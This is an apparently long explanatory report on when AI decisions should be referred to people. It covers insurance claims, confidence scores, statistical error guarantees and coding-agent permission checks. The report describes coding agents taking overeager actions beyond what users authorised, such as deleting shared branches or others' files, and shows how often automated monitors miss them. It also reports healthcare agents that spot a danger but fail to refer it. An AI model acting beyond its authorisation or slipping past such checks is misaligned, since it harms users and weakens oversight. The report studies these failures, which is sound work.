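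A private insurer could test its operators by attaching wrong suggestions to 100 old claims with known answers and slipping them into the operators' queues over several months. At £20 a review, this would cost £2,000 in operator time. If the operators stopped only a third of the wrong suggestions and never overturned a correct one, a review would pay for itself only on claims scored below 0.85.

Green reports no trial of his two-stage institutional review, and it wouldn't remove the need to catch individual mistakes. An algorithm that passes every test and is right on 99% of claims still gets 100 in 10,000 wrong. The review can establish whether human sign-off would catch many of those mistakes, but it can't catch them itself.

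### Approval prompts that people stop reading

Coding agents have tested sign-off on a much larger scale. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for approval before each command or file change, which could mean hundreds of prompts a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users were accepting 93% of prompts at that point, and 97% by the time of Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

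A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading, because a careful developer would also approve 97 commands in 100 if that many were harmless and useful. Anthropic contrasts this figure with Claude Code's plans, 39% of which users reject. Users clearly engage with plans, but they may reject one because it takes the wrong approach to the software, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how closely they look for danger.

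Users' settings are better evidence that the permission prompts had stopped working as a safeguard. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose with experience.

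The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, an instruction to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

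Two companies responded by using a model in place of the human approver. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced an option in Codex, its coding agent, that sends actions beyond the agent's usual limits to a separate reviewing agent (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Anthropic went further in August by making its automated check, auto mode, the default on most individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by 12 November, though a few set-ups, including one for health data, still started with manual approval.

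### What the automated check judges

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run at once. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance, although Claude Code ignores any permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because developers keep a version history that lets them inspect the changes.
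3. Everything else goes to the check, a separate language model. This tier includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The check has two stages. First, the model quickly decides whether to allow the action, with instructions to block it if in doubt. If the model allows the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before making the final decision. If it blocks the action again, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and tells it to look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to approve actions again.

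The check covers what the action would actually do and whether the user agreed to it. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a project), and the agent prepares to delete them from the shared server. The check should block this because the deletion is destructive and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Anthropic's check doesn't use the agent's uncertainty. It is designed mainly for overeager actions, where the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, and an overeager agent may be very confident. The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the check performed worse on overeager actions. Giving it only the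 agent's actions produced the fewest misses, but the check then blocked things that users had plainly requested.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured both kinds of error after each stage:

| Test cases | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' real work | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
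| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the wrong blocks, but it also lets through more than twice as many overeager actions. Whether it is worth using depends on how common those actions are and how much harm they do. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were overeager (an invented figure), the second stage would prevent about 810 wrong blocks and let through one more overeager action. A wrong block usually means one retry for the agent, so preventing 810 of them would justify the deletion of a scratch file but not of a customer database.

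The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as approval. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

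Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It is an improvement for people who have turned the prompts off or no longer read them.

### People and the check on the same commands

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command could not run, even if the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

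Combining the two would have done little better than the check alone. The testers stopped only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, compared with nearly 15% of those it caught. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to spot too. Ghanem's independence ratio measures this kind of overlap.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Even if fatigue explains the whole decline, most testers who had seen few prompts still approved the dangerous command.

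If the insurer's operators were that inattentive, sign-off would rarely be worth its cost. About a third of the 500 claims scored below 0.80 are wrong. Operators who caught 13.6% of those errors would save the insurer about £9,000, but the reviews would cost £10,000.

But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with no real project to damage. A developer who could lose a year's work might read more carefully. The commands were also "clearly" dangerous by design, so the 89% may not apply to subtler mistakes. The experiment does show that people can approve clearly dangerous commands when prompts are routine and they have nothing of their own at stake.

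Anthropic's data from real work have different weaknesses. The company looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they gave the agent. A model graded the harm. And because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

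The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant prompts. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he also points to the 11% of dangerous commands it let through and asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to the data and tools that could cause harm.

### When only the user knows the limits

An independent test in November was much less favourable. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. The requests were deliberately vague about what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code's check approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (54%). Qwen Code's check approved 80% of such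 actions, and Codex's approved 93%. None of the checks blocked forbidden actions at a significantly higher rate than permitted ones.

These results are compatible with the 89%, because the mistakes were of a different kind. Deleting a file may be reasonable unless it belongs to a colleague. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, the rule against the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. The researchers repeated the test with and without an added sentence stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files from one project's development area. Claude Code's check missed 67% of the same forbidden actions without the sentence and 8% with it, and wrong blocks fell from 42% to 2%. (The 67% differs from the earlier 54% because the check's decisions varied between runs.)

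A person approving the deletion might well have known whose files they were. This is the clearest case for keeping people involved, although Yang and colleagues didn't test how often people would use what they know. Their results also show that a check can miss forbidden actions when it doesn't have the results of earlier actions. For example, a command to cancel job 4172 doesn't show who owns the job. A reconstruction of such a check, tested with several models, missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when it was given the limits, and 4% when it was also given the earlier results.

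Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on such systems. A manager at Garner Health has set his agent not to send messages to other people without approval. Both have in effect added their own rule based on the consequences of an action.

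### Whether fewer prompts would restore attention

If fatigue is the problem, one remedy is to ask people less often and only about actions that need review. Suppose again that 10 in 10,000 actions are overeager. A user who approves everything by hand sees one overeager action per 1,000 prompts. If Claude Code instead asked only about actions that both stages blocked, the user would see about 48 prompts, and eight, or one in six, would concern an overeager action. A user who saw real problems that often would have a much better reason to keep reading the prompts.

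The most direct test so far found no sign that people become stricter when they review only selected actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to review all 18 actions. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven oversteps. The first group approved 40% of the oversteps and the second approved 46%, a difference small enough to be chance.

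The study doesn't rule out the remedy. Eighteen prompts are too few to cause fatigue, nothing real was at stake, and the prompts didn't tell people that a model had flagged these actions. Some of the approvals were also sensible. More than 80% of people in each group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

How closely people watch an agent also depends on more than the number of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that software practitioners' monitoring varied with the apparent risk of the task, their trust in the agent, the time they had and how tired they were. Fewer prompts should reduce tiredness but could also increase trust, which would lead people to check less. Participants also cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could undo it,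 so a prompt that showed both would give them more to judge than the text of a command does.

Stating limits before the agent starts may do more good than reviewing its actions later. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated in the request, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 attempts. But the researchers took those limits from the answer key, and real users may not think of every limit or may not want to commit themselves. A third group in Yan's study could set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about under those rules. Their categories were much broader than the limits Yang and colleagues supplied, and it is easier to say which files an agent may delete today than whether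 it may ever delete anything.

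## Do the scores pick out the wrong decisions?

Every rule described so far, except fixed lists and limits stated in advance, relies on wrong decisions tending to get low scores. A firm can test this on past cases whose right answers it knows. It sorts the cases by score, calculates what the selective risk would have been at each level of coverage if it had automated only the highest-scoring cases, and plots the results as a risk–coverage curve.

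### Random and perfect ranking

Two imaginary rankings help to judge a curve. If the insurer ranked its 10,000 claims at random, selective risk would be about 5% at every level of coverage. If it ranked them perfectly, the 500 wrong decisions would all be at the bottom, so it could refer those and automate the other 95% without error. Its actual score lies between the two, since referring the 500 lowest-scoring claims catches 165 of the errors and leaves a selective risk of 3.5%.

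No real score ranks perfectly, because some errors are unpredictable. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, break down the gap between a real curve and the perfect one. Some of the gap comes from chance (half of the fence claims will go wrong whatever their score), the model's limitations, small test samples and changes in the data since training. The rest is ranking error, which a better score could remove.

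The usual summary of ranking quality is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The insurer's is about 0.85. The AUROC leaves out the model's accuracy, so *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* recommends a measure that includes both. It takes the share of all cases that are automated and wrong, and averages it over every level of coverage. The formula is:

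(1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

The insurer's result is 0.8%, compared with 2.5% for a random ranking and 0.1% for a perfect one. An older measure, the area under the risk–coverage curve itself, gives too much weight to a single confident mistake because that mistake can dominate the error rate when coverage is low. Any average over the curve can also hide the part that matters, so an insurer that can review 15% of its claims should compare scores at 85% coverage.

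### Calibrated scores that rank badly

Suppose three models each decide the same 1,000 claims and get 100 wrong:

| Model | Scores it gives | Right decisions | Well calibrated? | Selective risk after referring 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 on all 1,000 | 900 | Yes | 10% |
| B | 0.99 on 800, 0.54 on 200 | 792 and 108 | Yes | 1% |
| C | 0.999 on 800, 0.96 on 200 | 792 and 108 | No | 1% |

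Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing which claims to review. Model C is badly overconfident, and a threshold of 0.95 would let all its decisions through. But model C's scores rank claims exactly as well as model B's, so the insurer could fix the problem by raising the threshold to 0.97.

Recalibrating a score without changing the order of the cases cannot reduce ranking error, because the same cases still pass at any given coverage. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, made the scores much better calibrated but left the gap to perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap the most, because it reordered the cases. A correction that varies with the kind of case can also reorder them. If the insurer lowers the scores for fires by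 four points and raises those for leaks by three, some leaks will move above fires that used to rank higher.

In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) gave language models the same exam questions in English and 16 African languages, and calculated what share of the questions they could answer in each African language without exceeding their English error rate. The average was 7.6%. It would have been 50.8% with a perfect ranking of the same answers, in which every correct answer came above every wrong one. Recalibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 43 percentage points to about 5, but the models could still answer only 7.5% of the questions. A service that held itself to the English error rate in these languages would have to refer more than 90% of the questions to a person, on average.

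### When the language model makes the choice

Some designs let the language model decide when to refer a case to a human, instead of ranking cases. *Act or Escalate?* tested this on four sets of recorded human decisions: hotel bookings that guests kept or cancelled, loan approvals, Wikipedia comments that readers judged toxic or not, and film ratings. It used a fifth set, of moral dilemmas for driverless cars, as a side check.

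Each of the eight models first predicted what the person had decided. For this, it received a sentence stating the accuracy of a simple rule on similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or refer the case. The researchers fitted a straight line to the model's referral rate at different accuracies, and took the point where the line crossed 50% as its implied threshold.

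These thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would refer more than half of its cases even if the rule were never wrong. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger of two Qwen models had a higher threshold than the smaller (81% against 56%), but the larger of two GPT-5 models had a lower one (53% against 91%).

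The researchers then left out the sentence about accuracy and used each model's new referral rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The inferred estimate was too high in 201 of 304 comparisons, or 66%. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average estimate but also one of the highest thresholds for acting, so a firm cannot predict a model's threshold from its confidence. The method is indirect, and leaving out the sentence could also have changed the models' behaviour for other reasons.

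The gains described earlier came from combining stated costs with longer reasoning. Reasoning alone didn't help the smaller Qwen model. Its predictions improved, but it referred too few cases.

The fine-tuned model made near-perfect choices only when it was given the sentence about accuracy. Without that sentence, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Its 84% success rate in that test overstates its ability, because the test included extreme cost ratios at which any plausible accuracy leads to the same choice. When an error cost four times as much as a referral, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. At the insurer's prices, where the ratio is 20, a made-up accuracy of 80% would lead it to send every claim to an operator.

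The sentence described accuracy on similar cases, so it was in effect a local measure. But the researchers counted a choice as correct if it had the lower expected cost at that accuracy, whether or not the prediction was right. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to follow a local score, but it does not show that the score identifies wrong predictions.

### Four ways to score a language model's answer

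A firm that wants to set its own threshold has four main kinds of score to choose from:

| Score | How to compute it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Combine the probabilities the model gave to the words, or parts of words, in its answer | Access to those probabilities |
| Agreement between samples | Ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers match | Several runs per case |
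| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely it is to be right | Only its text output |
| Trained probe | Train a small classifier to predict errors from the model's internal activity | Access to the model's internals and past cases with known answers |

**Token probability** did well on Grimbly's English questions, with an AUROC of 0.82, but its AUROC was only 0.60 in the African languages. Even in English, it fell to 0.54 on the hardest tenth of the questions. Much of the score's success therefore came from separating easy questions from hard ones. If a firm has already automated its easy cases by some other rule, the score is likely to be less useful on the rest.

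Token probabilities are also more reliable in some models than in others. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), the open model Gemma gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.936 but was right on 72.8% of questions. On one test of logical inference, only 63.2% of even the most confident half of its answers were right.

**Agreement between samples** takes more compute to measure than a single-answer score and often adds little. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different scores identified the maths problems that a small Qwen model could solve. Agreement among five answers achieved an F1 of 0.78, averaged over solvable and unsolvable problems, compared with 0.76 for the lowest token probability in a single answer. Semantic entropy, which groups the five answers by meaning and measures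 how spread out they are, achieved 0.75.

The same researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to predict whether it could solve a problem. Its predictions scored 0.80 on maths without the model writing out a solution first, but only 0.64 on science. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on just the labels "solve" and "delegate", it kept only 13% of its maths ability. The model was meant to hand problems to a stronger AI system, not a person.

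For three models in Grimbly's study, even the African-language answers with the most agreement were wrong more often than the same model's English answers as a whole, so no agreement threshold could bring the African-language error rate down to the English one.

**Stated confidence** is the easiest score to obtain and often the least reliable. *Act or Escalate?* did not ask for a number, but studies that ask for one usually find overconfidence too. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's forecasts at 93% confidence came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true 44% of the time. One reason may be that the number reflects whether the model would give the answer to a user more than whether the answer is right. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes experiments in which models stated a confidence and later made that choice. The stated number predicted the choice better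 than it predicted correctness, while token probabilities tracked correctness.

Results vary widely even within one study. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which covers rare diseases, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from near chance to 0.90 across models. The model with 0.90 was still of little use, because it was right on only about 4% of the cases. If it decided only the 10% of cases where it was most confident, at most 43% of those decisions could be right, even with perfect ranking.

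**Trained probes** have the best recent results on calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared probes with stated confidence on two model families and four sets of factual questions. The probe did better in all 24 comparisons of calibration, ranking and overall probability error, and its calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes did better than stated confidence in all three subject areas it tested. The probes were generally better calibrated when they used the model's activity after it had worked out a solution.

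A probe may be detecting hard questions rather than wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in a model's reasoning, internal activity added little to a simple measure of question difficulty when comparing different questions, but still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Spotting hard questions is useful for sign-off, but a firm may be able to do that more cheaply without a probe. A firm that buys its model from a supplier usually can't use one.

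### Scores for an agent's actions

Each step an agent takes depends on the ones before. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, an early mistake can spread to later steps, so errors tend to come in runs. An agent may be confident about deleting the files in a folder it misidentified three steps earlier.

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) compared 15 scores on 2,411 steps that a Qwen model took through simulated household tasks, such as finding an object and heating it. Another language model, GPT-5.2, labelled each step as useful or not. Three scores based only on token probabilities had the highest AUROCs, from 0.68 to 0.71. The scores that used several samples ranged from 0.55 to 0.67. The token scores worked less well when computed on the agent's written reasoning than on the action it chose.

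The researchers then used the scores to decide when the small model, Qwen, should hand a step to a larger one, GPT-5.2. No person was involved. On 400 household tasks, Qwen completed 68.3% alone and 80.8% when it referred its least certain steps, about 15% of the total, to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3%, at nearly three times the cost of the combined system.

But handing GPT-5.2 about as many steps chosen at random raised the success rate to 77.0%, so most of the improvement came from using GPT-5.2 at all, and the remaining 3.8 points could partly be chance. Referrals also clustered late in the tasks, probably because the small model became less certain as it got further off course. Late referral is fine in a simulated kitchen if the larger model can still recover, but it is much less useful for sign-off on a server, where the harmful command may come before the uncertainty rises.

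Asking an agent to predict its own success works poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work started tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates from a standard review of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates.

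### Missed referrals in health care

In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested referral to people, though only in simulation. They wrote 40 scenarios, such as a patient's message about a wound after an operation, and turned them into 400 episodes. Some episodes had a missing fact, an outdated summary, a contradiction or a warning sign that arrived late. The model could answer, ask for clarification, decline or immediately refer the case to a clinician.

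Five open models missed between 32% and 97% of the referrals that the benchmark required, even though the prompt said a missed referral was worse than an unnecessary one. The best model chose an acceptable action in 97% of the unaltered episodes but in only 78% of those with a contradiction. Models often identified the danger without acting on it. When a new blood test showed high potassium and the request was for more potassium, one model identified the danger but declined to answer instead of alerting anyone, and gave its confidence as 95%.

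Stated confidence was little help in catching these failures. It averaged between 0.83 and 0.95 for every model and barely differed between right and wrong choices. When the researchers looked for the best confidence threshold on a separate set of episodes, the best rule for all five models was to leave the model's choice unchanged.

Simple checks on the text did better. The researchers searched for contradictions, missing facts and dangerous symptoms, and combined the results with the model's confidence. Missed referrals fell to between 12% and 24%, while 7% to 17% of the other episodes went to a clinician unnecessarily. Leaving out the model's confidence did not worsen these results, and for one model it improved them.

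But the checks relied on fixed phrases that the researchers had chosen with the scenarios in mind. The checks caught all 30 examples that used those phrases and none of 30 rewordings, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath". The words "pharmacy, lot number", which contain "arm" and "numb", triggered a check for a numb arm. The scenarios were also artificial, the largest model had under 10 billion parameters, and a single researcher set the right answers without review by clinicians. The miss rates are therefore weak evidence about today's leading models. More generally, a case can contain visible reasons for referral that a confidence score doesn't reflect.

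### Plain confidence against local measures

Few studies directly compare neighbourhood measures with plain confidence at finding wrong decisions. The closest result in *ReDAct* is for semantic density, which measures how closely a model's other sampled answers cluster around the chosen one. Semantic density had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.71 for the best token score. But its neighbourhood consists of possible answers rather than past cases, so the result is of little use for judging the local measures in Howso's software.

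In a large 2023 study cited by Rabanser and Papernot, plain confidence (the probability of the top answer) was often hard to beat. Some recent methods therefore use neighbours to improve confidence scores instead of replacing them. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) mentions one that retrieves stored examples to calibrate the scores of models that match images with text.

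Local measures should help most on unfamiliar cases, because plain confidence gets worse there. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, the gap to perfect ranking grew as they corrupted photographs more heavily, and when a cancer detector received tissue images from a hospital outside its training data. In the forecasting study, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587 on questions from one unfamiliar news source. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes earlier work in which raw confidence became unreliable on questions from a new subject area. A separately trained error predictor did better there if its training included some examples from outside the original area.

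This doesn't show that counting neighbours would have caught the errors. A local measure that flags the houseboat may also flag many unusual claims that the model handles correctly, at £20 each.

The insurer's model was wrong on 40 of the 100 holiday-let claims that passed the 0.95 threshold. If a local measure flagged exactly those 100 claims, reviewing them would cost £2,000 and prevent £16,000 of errors, assuming the operators made no mistakes. Selective risk would fall from 1.1% to 0.6%. If the measure also flagged 700 claims that the model had decided correctly, the extra reviews would cancel the net saving of £14,000.

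Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict the first one's errors. If it can't do so better than the first model's own confidence, there is probably little ranking error left to remove. A count of errors among similar past cases is a simple version of that second model. The insurer could replay a month of claims and use each score to choose 1,500 for review. Choosing by confidence leaves 185 errors among the other 8,500, so a local score that left 150 would be better with the same number of reviews. For a fair test, the similar cases must come from earlier months, and the insurer must know the right answer for every claim, including those that no operator saw.

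### Error gaps between groups

A score can rank cases well overall but badly within one group of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, then raised the confidence threshold below which cases are referred. Average accuracy improved on all five, but when the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell. On pairs of sentences, referring half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group.

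Their X-ray task shows how this can happen. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube to drain it, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently clear patients who have fluid but no tube, and they are the most likely to need treatment. A higher threshold removes the cases the model is unsure about but leaves these confident mistakes.

Jones and colleagues also prove a general result about how raising the threshold affects accuracy. They assign each case a value equal to the model's confidence, positive if the model was right and negative if it was wrong. If these values have a symmetric distribution with a fairly ordinary single-peaked shape, raising the threshold improves accuracy in groups where the model is right more than half the time and reduces it in groups where the model is right less than half the time.

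To fix this, they trained the model to do well on the group where it was least accurate, so that accuracy was similar across groups before any threshold applied. Raising the threshold then helped every group. This kind of training requires the firm to know the groups in the training data, which it often doesn't, as with the hidden groups of X-rays that Bissoto and colleagues found.

Sahoo and colleagues tested whether a different score could help without retraining, using three image models on photographs of land birds and water birds, some with the wrong background. When they used the margin, which is the difference between the model's top two options, and set the threshold for 80% coverage, the share of cases the model decided was 13 to 22 percentage points lower in one group than overall. Using only the strength of the top option cut that gap to between 4 and 6 points, but raised selective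 risk by about two points. On a second dataset, of everyday objects in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one of the three models, adding random noise to the margin would have been a better way to even out coverage.

The share of predictions withheld does not always differ greatly between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether pupils will answer a question correctly. With a target of withholding 20% of predictions, the actual rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category. It varied more by age, from 15% to 18% for younger year groups and from 22% to 29% for older ones. Checks on a few broad categories can also miss smaller groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds affect small subgroups most, and proposes withholding a prediction only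 when the data give enough evidence to reject both possible answers.

Being referred more often can help a group, depending on how well operators judge its cases. A holiday-let owner whose claim goes to an operator waits longer but may avoid a 40% chance of a wrong decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that referral can widen existing gaps where uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

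A firm could set a separate threshold for each group, but it would need enough checked cases in each one. At 150 claims per group, the same sample size as for testing operators on bicycle claims, the insurer would have to check 3,000 claims to cover 20 groups, at a cost of £60,000.

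## Can a threshold guarantee an error rate?

A risk–coverage curve describes claims that the insurer has already checked, and the error rate among those claims may be low by chance. To promise that fewer than 1% of next month's automated claim decisions will be wrong, the insurer must allow for that possibility. Statistical methods can do this, provided next month's claims resemble the checked ones.

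### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose the insurer draws a random sample of claims scored above its threshold, establishes the right answer for each and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing n claims without an error would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. An error-free random sample of 299 automated claims therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the conclusion that selective risk is below 1%. The 95% describes the method. If a threshold's true error rate is 1% or more, this test will pass it at most 5% of the time.

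If the sample contains errors, the insurer needs a larger sample to make the same statement. It needs 473 claims with one error, 628 with two, and 773 with three.

Trying several thresholds also requires a larger sample, because each one could pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% risk equally among them. With ten thresholds, each gets 0.5%, and a sample with no errors must contain 528 claims instead of 299.

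These numbers depend on the cases being independent. If all 299 claims came from the same storm, they would be much weaker evidence about next month's claims. Chatrath and colleagues therefore group related cases, such as those from one patient or customer, when they calculate how sure they can be.

### Choosing a threshold from the sample

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) turned this into a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk. The user supplies a trained model, a score, a target error rate and a sample of labelled cases. The procedure sorts the cases by score and tries the middle case's score as the threshold. If the upper limit on the error rate is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. Each step halves the range, so 3,000 cases need 12 steps, and the correction divides the permitted 5% by 12.

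For small photographs in ten categories, the target was an error rate of at most 1%, with 99.9% confidence. With the chosen threshold, the network decided 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With 100 categories and a target of 2%, it decided only 21% of images. The method works with any score, but with a bad one the network decides fewer images. If the error rate doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises, the search for a threshold can also end with an upper limit on the error rate that is well above the target.

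*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests each candidate threshold against the hypothesis that its error rate is above the target. In one version, the firm fixes the order of the tests before looking at the data, usually from the highest threshold down, and stops the first time it can't reject the hypothesis. Each test can then use the full 5% significance level, with no correction for multiple tests.

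Suppose the insurer checks 3,000 random past claims and wants a selective risk below 2%:

| Threshold | Checked claims above it | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% | 1.0% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 2,100 | 24 | 1.1% | 1.6% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 2,550 | 56 | 2.2% | 2.7% | Fail, so stop |

The insurer can use a threshold of 0.95, but not 0.90. It could also move up to 0.99 later without another test, because the 95% confidence applies jointly to all the thresholds that passed.

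The number of error-free cases needed also depends heavily on the formula. For decisions that are either right or wrong, both methods can use exact binomial probabilities, which give the figure of 299. Hoeffding's inequality, a common general-purpose formula, also handles partly correct answers, but one standard form of it requires more than 18,000 error-free cases to support the same statement.

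### Guarantees that hold on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a different kind of guarantee, a bound on the expected loss for the next case. The loss must have a known maximum and must never rise as the rule becomes more cautious. The cases must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Selective risk does not meet the second condition. If two of 100 automated claims are wrong and both have very high scores, raising the threshold can remove 50 correct claims and keep both errors, which increases selective risk from 2% to 4%. The share of *all* claims that are both automated and wrong meets the condition, because raising the threshold never increases it.

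To keep that share at or below 1%, the insurer counts the errors in its sample that would have been automated, adds one in case the next claim is also wrong, and divides by the sample size plus one. At a threshold of 0.95, this gives 25 ÷ 3,001, or 0.8%, so the threshold passes. The insurer could lower the threshold as long as the sample contained no more than 29 automated errors.

This takes less evidence than the earlier tests but gives the insurer a weaker guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the average is over the samples the insurer might have drawn as well as over new claims, so an insurer with an unlucky sample could have an error rate above 1% for as long as it used the threshold. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid rule of this kind without adding assumptions.

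Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to selective risk itself, at the price of a penalty for instability. The penalty depends on K, the furthest the threshold moves in the ranking when the firm removes any one case from its data. For a target error rate α below one half and n checked cases, it is:

2 × (1 − α) × average K ÷ (n + 1)

With a 2% target, 3,000 claims and an average K of 10, the penalty is about 0.65 percentage points. The paper adds this directly to the permitted error rate, but its algebra appears to require dividing the penalty by coverage first, which makes it 0.93 points at 70% coverage. K tends to be small when the score ranks cases well, and grows when the error rate stays close to the target over a long stretch of the ranking.

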